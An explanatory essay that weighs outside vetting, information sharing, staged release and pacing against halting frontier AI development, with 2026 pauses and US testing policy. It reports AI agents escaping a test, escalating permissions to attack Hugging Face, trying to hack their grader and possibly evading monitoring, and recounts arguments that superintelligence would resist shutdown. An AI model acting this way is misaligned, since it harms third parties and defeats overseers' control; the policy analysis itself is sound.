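# Outside vetting, shared safety information and staged release as alternatives to halting AI development

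## What racing risk is, and the options for reducing it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, at great cost, and each wants to release its next model before its rivals release theirs. Racing risk is the added danger that arises when these developers cut safety work to avoid falling behind. It does not include harm that frontier models could do even if only one company built them.

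Some people would reduce racing risk with a halt, which means stopping the training of more capable models, at one developer or at all of them, for a fixed or open-ended time. Under pacing, a milder option, developers agree to slow down without stopping. Others would let development continue but add checks. In a pre-release review, also called vetting or pre-deployment testing, people outside the developer examine a model before customers get it. Through information sharing, developers tell each other, and sometimes governments, what they have learned about dangers and how to contain them. In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few selected users, or releases it in a restricted form, and then gradually widens access.

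### Two firms near a launch date

Suppose two firms each have a model almost ready, with six weeks of safety tests left to run. Whichever launches first wins a market worth $1 billion; if they launch together, they split it. Launching without the tests adds a 2% chance of a serious accident that would cost the firm $10 billion, an expected cost of $200 million. (All these figures are invented.) If both firms finish their tests, each earns $500 million. If only one skips them, it takes the whole market and earns $800 million after the expected cost of an accident, while the other gets nothing. So each is tempted to skip, whatever the other does. But if both skip, they split the market and carry the accident risk, which leaves each with $300 million, $200 million less than if both had finished their tests.

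These sums leave out harm to the public and the harm that one firm's accident does to the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formally models the second omission. In its model, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what every developer stands to gain, and a contest over arrival dates decides who gets the commercial prize. Removing the contest as the first step closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and coordination. This result comes from a calibrated model, so it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

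In the example, finishing the tests would pay better whatever the rival does if an accident would cost the firm itself more than $25 billion, perhaps because courts would hold it liable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all keep competition from eroding safety. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one comment was that firms will release models even when they privately expect outsized harm, as car and chemical makers have done. Another was that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because they fear the backlash.

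There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. It tested whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and its title reports that falling behind drives unsafe development. However, participants in an idealised game are in a very different position from a company's board. Evidence from the industry itself is mostly anecdotal. According to The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*, a senior Microsoft executive reportedly spoke in 2023 of "very, very high" pressure from the chief executive to get new models to the public fast. Such pressure doesn't show that any tests were skipped, but OpenAI's own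 Charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

The race is close. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of an independent index of model quality. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described this as the lead changing hands "again".

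### A model's life, and where each measure acts

A halt applies to training, the weeks or months in which a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model and its abilities form. Information sharing can also affect training, without stopping it, if a rival passes on a method for making models safer. Vetting and staged release apply only once a model exists, and they govern its release. Much of the disagreement between the positions comes from whether to intervene in training or at release.

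The developer usually deploys the model internally next, using it for its own work, often well before the public hears of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, that outsiders know far less about these decisions than about public releases, and that formal internal rules for them may be largely absent. A review timed to the public launch therefore starts when the model is already in use. Reviewers could start earlier, and *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, proposes tests at intervals throughout a model's life.

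Then the developer tests the model, and this is where outside vetting normally comes in. The central tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The British testers use several kinds:

- Automated question sets, which software grades, cover a lot of ground cheaply.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, for instance to find a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system.
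- Expert red-teaming puts specialists in front of the model to probe it by hand.
- Uplift studies compare people working with the model to people working with, say, an ordinary search engine.

The lightest round takes one to two weeks from start to report, and the deepest can take several weeks, which is a long time for a firm in the same position as the two above.

How much testers can learn about a model depends partly on their access to it. Black-box access lets them see only what goes into the model and what comes out, while white-box access also lets them examine its internal workings. How much they can learn may also depend on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

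Testers also look at safeguards, the measures that keep a model from being misused or acting harmfully. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others are added around it, such as a filter on its answers. Testers may switch safeguards off to learn what the model could do if they failed, or leave them on and try to get past them. Successful attacks are common. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 of them on models then on the market from seven developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

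What a developer does with such findings should follow from its safety framework, the document in which it commits itself to rules about dangerous capabilities. Most of these rules are tied to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specific measures once a model reaches them. In the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared, reaching one of Meta's thresholds led to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development", whereas Anthropic and OpenAI required stronger safeguards and security at each successive threshold. The same finding could therefore keep a model off the market at one firm and lead another to add a filter. The thresholds are also based on what a model can do, so the likelihood of harm has to be inferred. In US aviation, a regulator specifies that the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.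 AI developers mostly have no comparable figure, and they set their own thresholds.

A limited release may follow, often to trusted partners. These are organisations that the developer chooses to receive a model before the public does, usually for defensive work such as finding and repairing security flaws. The stages of a staged release vary greatly in length. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted defenders from 30 September 2026 and opened it to paying customers in general on 13 October, according to a Japanese newsletter, FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026). PYMNTS reported in November that OpenAI kept GPT-6 Cyber for security customers it had approved.

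Most developers keep a publicly released model on their own computers and sell access to it, so they can still tighten a safeguard or withdraw the product. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Staged release offers little control after that, so any review should happen before the weights are released.

Models still need testing after public release, because developers keep updating them. A web-search tool, a longer memory for text or additional training on a special subject can each change what a model can do, and the British testers list such changes as reasons to test again. Outsiders may also find new ways round the safeguards, which is another reason to retest. Information sharing matters most at this stage, because if a developer reports an attack on its own safeguards, its rivals can check whether the attack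 works on theirs.

### The actors

The main US developers are Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All five voluntarily let the US government test their models before release, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026. Meta and Amazon also build large models, as do Chinese companies such as Baidu, some of which publish their models' weights.

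The US tester is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and still has no permanent basis in law. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the standards agency that houses it.)

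Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and weak safeguards. In *Early lessons*, its staff called the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

METR and Apollo Research are private external evaluators, organisations outside the developers that test models or check safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own. According to FORSMILE, Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. This is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Apollo Research, based in Britain, focuses on deception, such as a model concealing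 its aims from the people overseeing it.

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own nonprofit. Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed six member firms in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not on the list. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members exchange information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern" such as help with weapons. The last category is delicate because a warning that a model can now do something dangerous contains some safety information and some capability information. Safety information is knowledge of how to make models safer, and capability information is knowledge of how capable models are or how to make them more so.

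### The letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, brought the choice between halting and doing something less to a wide audience. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and its co-signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

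The demand for a pause was narrower than people often remember. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it covered neither AI research in general nor products already on sale. The signatories also wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. They saw the halt as a way to get outside vetting.

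No major developer stopped. Within days, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Google's chief executive would not commit to a pause. Six months later the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that companies acknowledged the possible need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, Max Tegmark, the physicist who had led the effort, attributed the companies' reluctance to intense competition. His explanation matches the racing risk in the two-firm example, but he organised the letter, and companies that thought the danger small would have behaved in the same way.

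In July 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior staff at AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, Democracy Now! reported. They wanted the option of buying time but did not ask for an immediate stop.

### Five questions

Whether checks around release can stand in for a halt depends on five questions, and on each of them informed people disagree.

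1. Do tests find the dangers? A review is worth little if the testers have too little access, or if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.
2. Do they come in time? A model may already have spent months in internal use, and a launch date leaves few weeks for testing.
3. Who controls the reviewers? Developers often choose them, pay them and decide what they see. A developer may also ask for redaction, the removal of information from a review before publication.
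4. Do findings change decisions? An alarming report matters only if somebody then delays a release, restricts it or repairs the model.
5. What happens to the race? In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, audits can lower the risk of catastrophe, but each developer still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

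## The case for halting, and for slowing down together

People who want a halt expect discouraging answers to most of these questions. They fear superintelligence most, which is AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. They doubt that any check around a release could make it safe to build.

### The argument for a halt

The best-known version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, set it out for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers make an AI model through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in situations unlike its training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which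 gave people a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, after which people invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. They expect AI to develop aims that depart from its training in similarly unpredictable ways. They argue that a superintelligence with such aims would have reasons to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, and that it would be capable of both. They conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

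Many researchers don't think this outcome is certain. Models learn from human writing, so their aims may end up closer to human ones than the comparison with evolution suggests, and developers can correct a model over many versions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections work only while a model is too weak to resist them. They argue that developers would have only one chance to get the first model that could resist right, because a failure would kill everyone. Someone who thinks this has a 10% chance of happening might still consider that reason enough to halt development.

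The two want a halt with no fixed end. Yudkowsky declined to sign the March 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, tracks specialised AI chips and bans research towards superintelligence. Existing AI products would stay in use. The drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

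The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 attracted signatories who don't share MIRI's certainty. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore end when these conditions are met, rather than on a set date like the 2023 pause. It also covers less, since a developer could keep improving a model for medical research, for example. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or when a model in training counts as a step towards superintelligence. A cap on computing power, as in MIRI's draft, is one way to set that threshold.

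US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote on 30 November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Why review might not be a substitute

Supporters of a halt have four main objections to relying on outside review instead:

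1. Tests cannot certify a system that may be able to outwit its testers.
2. A model can do harm before its release, when a release review has not yet happened.
3. Developers submit to review voluntarily, so they can ignore the findings or withdraw.
4. Developers go on building more capable models while reviewers examine the current one.

If all four hold, review leaves most of the danger in place. A halt could still be the wrong choice, because it might also fail or its drawbacks might be too great.

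Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. Events in 2026 gave some support to this worry. In July, AI agents at OpenAI (models that act on their own with software tools) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the "grader" responsible for evaluating their performance. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research later reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

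However, reviewers caught that flaw, as intended. OpenAI also set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. They escaped, but the company found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from its monitors, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. Although this is OpenAI's account of its own defences, it seems that people can learn a lot by testing current models. The objection applies fully only to models much more capable than these, and nobody knows how much warning tests would give as models approach that level.

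The Hugging Face attack is a clear example of harm before release. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives OpenAI's version of events. The company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse requests. The models used a previously unknown flaw in an intermediary server, gained extra permissions until they reached a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might host the solutions to the test. A review just before public launch could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test of a model that was nowhere near launch. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of models could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,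 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

But Amodei has since proposed a law, described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, under which developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine models, and regulators could block a model's release, internal use or training.

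A law of this kind would also answer the complaint that review is voluntary, so developers can ignore it. That complaint is currently fair in the United States, but it applies equally to a voluntary halt. No major developer stopped after the 2023 letter, for example.

METR measured how fast development was continuing in the meantime by studying internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei published his call for a slowdown in the middle of that period. METR cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work. Its job was to measure the pace, not to restrain it, which illustrates the objection that a company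 can admit outside reviewers and accelerate at the same time.

Three of these objections apply to review as developers practise it now, and lawmakers could largely answer them by requiring reviews that begin before training and can block it. Such a review would itself amount to a halt whenever reviewers found a serious problem. Only the objection about outwitting the testers applies to every form of review.

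### What speaks against a halt

The most common reply is that a developer who halts alone loses the lead to someone else. Suppose the leading firm is three months ahead and stops for a year. After three months its rival reaches the same level and carries on. The leader can delay the most capable model in the world by three months at most, however long it stops, and after that the most capable model is developed under the rival's safety practices. This assumes that the rival keeps its speed, but it might slow down if it had been copying the leader. Amodei puts the usual gap between US developers at a few months or less, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By the same arithmetic, a halt by every US developer would delay the most capable model by a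 year at most if Chinese developers carried on.

Anthropic's own rules show how this reasoning affects a company. In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for more capable models. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

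The new rule, under which a firm pauses only if it has a significant lead, makes sense for a single firm because pausing without a lead gains the world almost no time. But if every developer adopted it, nobody would have to pause in a close race, even if they all thought the next model was dangerous. The rule would require a pause only when one firm was far ahead and the risk from racing was already low. Opponents of a halt can cite this as evidence that lone pauses don't work. Supporters can reply that companies keep such promises only until competition makes them hard to keep, which is why they want a treaty instead of a pledge.

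A general halt would avoid the problem of the lone leader, but somebody would have to verify and enforce it. MIRI's plan depends largely on tracking chips, which is easier than tracking ideas because the most advanced chips come from few factories and run in very large data centres. But at Anthropic, METR's researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with the research explained much of it. If better methods can speed up progress this much, inspectors who only count chips would miss a good deal. MIRI's draft bans some research for this reason, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

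Governments have shown little interest in halting or slowing AI development. When Amodei proposed merely slowing down, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Alberto reports both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a halt that leaves China out. He asks whether Amodei would want an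 indefinite pause that bound everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why Amodei expects to notice in time if it can't. These seem the right questions to press. If Amodei would refuse even a universal halt, his disagreement with MIRI is mainly about how dangerous AI is rather than about China.

Another reply is that safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying them to doing human psychology with bacteria. The objection is reasonable against the 2023 letter but weak against a halt today, which would stop the training of *more* capable models and leave researchers free to study the current ones. Amodei calls the current models an almost endless "gold mine"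 of insight. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work. MIRI's researchers are less hopeful that lessons from today's models would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is a reason to make a halt longer, and perhaps to question whether it could ever safely end.

### The middle position

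Pacing AI development is an option between halting it and carrying on as before. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter, AI company employees asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing. The letter had 1,171 signatories at first and soon more than 1,200. They explain that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

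In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argued that people who disagree about how near the danger is could still sign the letter, because it asks for a way to slow or stop AI development without asking anyone to use it yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Its signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

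The comments that signatories left beside their names show how much their views differ. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* highlighted a comment by Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people inside the companies are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would back any particular slowdown.

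Amodei went further on 12 September 2026. In the essay quoted above he argued that developers must slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
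2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. This might include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

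The evaluators in this plan would watch how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its promises, rather than test a finished model before launch. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei describing this level of detail as "nuts and bolts". His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. A developer will slow down more readily if it can trust that its rivals are slowing down too. The evaluators are meant to provide that trust, not to replace the slowdown. Without the agreement in the second step, they would have no common limit to check, and so far each developer has only its own commitments.

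An agreement would also need a way to measure progress. In November, thezvi reported, OpenAI published figures showing how its models had improved over time on "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed using it as a basis for pacing. Perplexity measures the results of the first stage of training, so it would probably miss much of what developers add later.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Others objected to the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A leading firm does gain if every firm keeps its position. Amodei may still be right, but this is a good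 reason to have somebody else set the limits. By November, Amodei was calling for legislation. Common Dreams reported that his proposals included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar and other supporters of a ban thought this was far from enough.

### The pauses of 2026

While people argued about slowing down, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. That work involved two stages of training. In pretraining, which comes first, a model learns from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

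| Developer | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
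| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI's August stop involved more than a two-week pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then let jobs resume one at a time. It used the pause to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses and to extend its monitoring. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would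 "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones. The wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for legislation. More than 100 employees are moving to safety projects, in addition to the dozens who had already moved. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, so pretraining has not begun as of December 2026.

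These pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training for days or weeks, without a law or its rivals' agreement, and stay in business. OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. The rise may have had other causes, but investors plainly did not panic. Anthropic also acted without an incident forcing it to, even though it had given up its pledge to pause nine months earlier.

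The OpenAI pauses were shorter than the gap between it and its rivals, and Anthropic's six weeks may be too, so none of them tested what a company does in a long halt, when waiting means falling behind. No rival agreed to stop at the same time, and the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with Meta's approach. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and Anthropic will do the same. When METR and Redwood published their review, three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, they had not verified its repairs to the weaknesses they had found.

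The time gained is small compared with the acceleration. If a developer improves its models twice as fast as the year before but stops completely for six weeks, it still makes almost 1.8 times the previous year's progress. Anthropic has delayed only the pretraining of one model, which is less than a complete stop.

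## The case for outside vetting before release

OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume training, and developers mostly judge for themselves when a model is safe to sell. Supporters of outside vetting would not restrict training, but they would have people with no stake in a powerful new model's success test it before it reached customers.

### Why bring in outsiders

In the example of the two firms, the staff who run the last six weeks of safety tests work for a company that loses its market if they find a serious fault. Even if they are honest, they may read an ambiguous result generously or decide that another week of testing would add little. An outside tester loses nothing if the launch is delayed. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," said Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, when she launched a state-run testing programme in November 2026,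 according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

Developers can also miss things they would want to know. Ten members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, pointed out that OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face for a week. They argued that voluntary reports and internal evaluations are not enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. The delay was a failure of monitoring rather than a bad release decision, but it makes the case for outside vetting easier to accept because nobody has to assume that the company was hiding anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed embarrassing behaviour by their own agents.

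A government tester also knows things that a company doesn't. Intelligence agencies may know which weaknesses in hospital or power networks hostile states are exploiting, and weapons specialists know at which steps amateurs usually fail when making a nerve agent. They could use this knowledge to build much better tests than anyone could from public sources, but they couldn't give those tests to a developer, because the questions alone would reveal secrets. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials who see a model early can also repair their own systems before anyone uses the model to attack them.

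Finally, vetting requires much less of developers than a halt does, because they can keep training new models. Gottheimer said his proposal for compulsory reviews "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Supporters of a halt object to this freedom, but it is also why vetting exists. Five leading US developers have agreed to government tests, while none of them has agreed to an open-ended halt.

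Aircraft are a closer parallel than cars for vetting AI before release, because an airline can't carry passengers in a new design until a regulator has certified it. People often compare AI with cars. The US government crash-tests cars and publishes the results, whereas AI developers largely police themselves, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out. This comparison supports outside testing better than it supports testing before release, because American carmakers certify their own cars and the government buys many of its test cars from dealers after they have gone on sale.

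### A government review, step by step

Most reviews in the United States so far have been voluntary, and they go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the agency sign an agreement. It settles who may see the model, what they may do with it and how they will protect the developer's secrets.
2. The developer gives the testers access, often to a version with reduced safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to break into a hospital's network, for example, testers still don't know whether it could do so for somebody who got round its refusal training.
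3. The agency tests the model. CAISI, the US testing centre, concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Testers may also ask how the developer built the model, what data it used and what its own attempts to break the safeguards found.
4. The testers report to the developer. They don't have to tell the public.
5. The developer decides whether to launch, repair, restrict or delay the model. It can also disregard the report.

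The quality of a review depends heavily on what the reviewers can examine. New York's programme has more than 80 scientists and access to a $500 million computing partnership, but according to Engadget it can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers, however independent they are, can't examine a model that a company hasn't shown to outsiders.

### From two agreements to five

The US system started in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these early agreements left out other frontier developers and made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

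In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, which was published in July 2025 and gives CAISI the lead in national security tests of AI. Meta and Amazon were not among the five companies. By then CAISI had been renamed and had come under a new administration, but Tom's Hardware judged that its core work was largely unchanged. This is some evidence that voluntary testing can survive a change of government.

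CAISI is fragile. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned within months. The administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

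### Executive Order 14409

The day before CAISI announced the new agreements, reports appeared that the White House was considering compulsory reviews. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had prompted the idea. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. By then the draft provided for a voluntary review of up to 90 days, though some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly because David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had raised concerns. This account comes from BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

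Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) instructs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models exceed the threshold after consulting other officials. The order calls such a model a "covered frontier model" but doesn't give a figure or define the term further, so whether a model is covered depends on a test the public can't see.

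The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. CAISI's separate agreements cover biological and chemical weapons, but the order doesn't name CAISI or explain how the two systems relate.

A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still comply. They are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. With a trusted-partner stage as short as Gemini 4 Argon's 13 days, officials could have a model for up to 43 days before the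 public.

The section ends with a provision that it cannot be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore stay out, or take part and then release a model against the testers' advice. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to join, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

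However, the clause limits only what that part of the order authorises, not the government's powers under other laws. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways round their safeguards. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says this blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government stopped at least part of a release in the same month that Trump signed an order without a licensing requirement.

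### The secret framework

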